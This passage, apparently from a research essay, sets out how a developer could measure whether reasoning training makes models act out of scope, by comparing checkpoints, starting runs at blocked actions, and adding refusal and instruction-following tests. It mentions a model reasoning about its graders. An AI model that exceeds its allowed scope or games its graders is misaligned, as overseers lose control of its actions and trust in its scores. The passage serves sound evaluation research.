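A developer could separate these effects by testing checkpoints from before and after reasoning training on the same tasks. Suppose the earlier checkpoint goes out of scope on 4% of short tasks and 10% of long ones, and the later checkpoint does so on 25% of long ones. Comparing the earlier checkpoint on short tasks with the later one on long tasks would show a 21-point rise, but the longer tasks account for 6 of those points and the training for only 15.

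Both checkpoints would need the same tools, time limits and system prompt, with outside safeguards switched off. Each run should start at the obstacle, as in OpenAI's tests with blocked actions and access warnings. Otherwise a weak model could look obedient only because it never reaches the obstacle. Running the same checkpoints on harmful requests, harmless requests and an IFEval-style test would show whether the abilities decline together. Scores after the final safety stage would show how much of any decline the developer had repaired.

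Even this would only measure the effect of the reasoning stage as a whole. To find out whether the reward caused the effect, the developer would have to repeat the stage from the same starting checkpoint with a penalty for going out of scope. That would be expensive for a frontier model, but the developer could use a smaller model trained with the same recipe.

The checkpoint tests should need far fewer resources, since developers already evaluate models during training. OpenAI reports how control over the chain of thought changed during Astra's reinforcement learning, and how often the model reasoned about its graders at different points. OpenAI could also publish refusal and scope scores for the same checkpoints.
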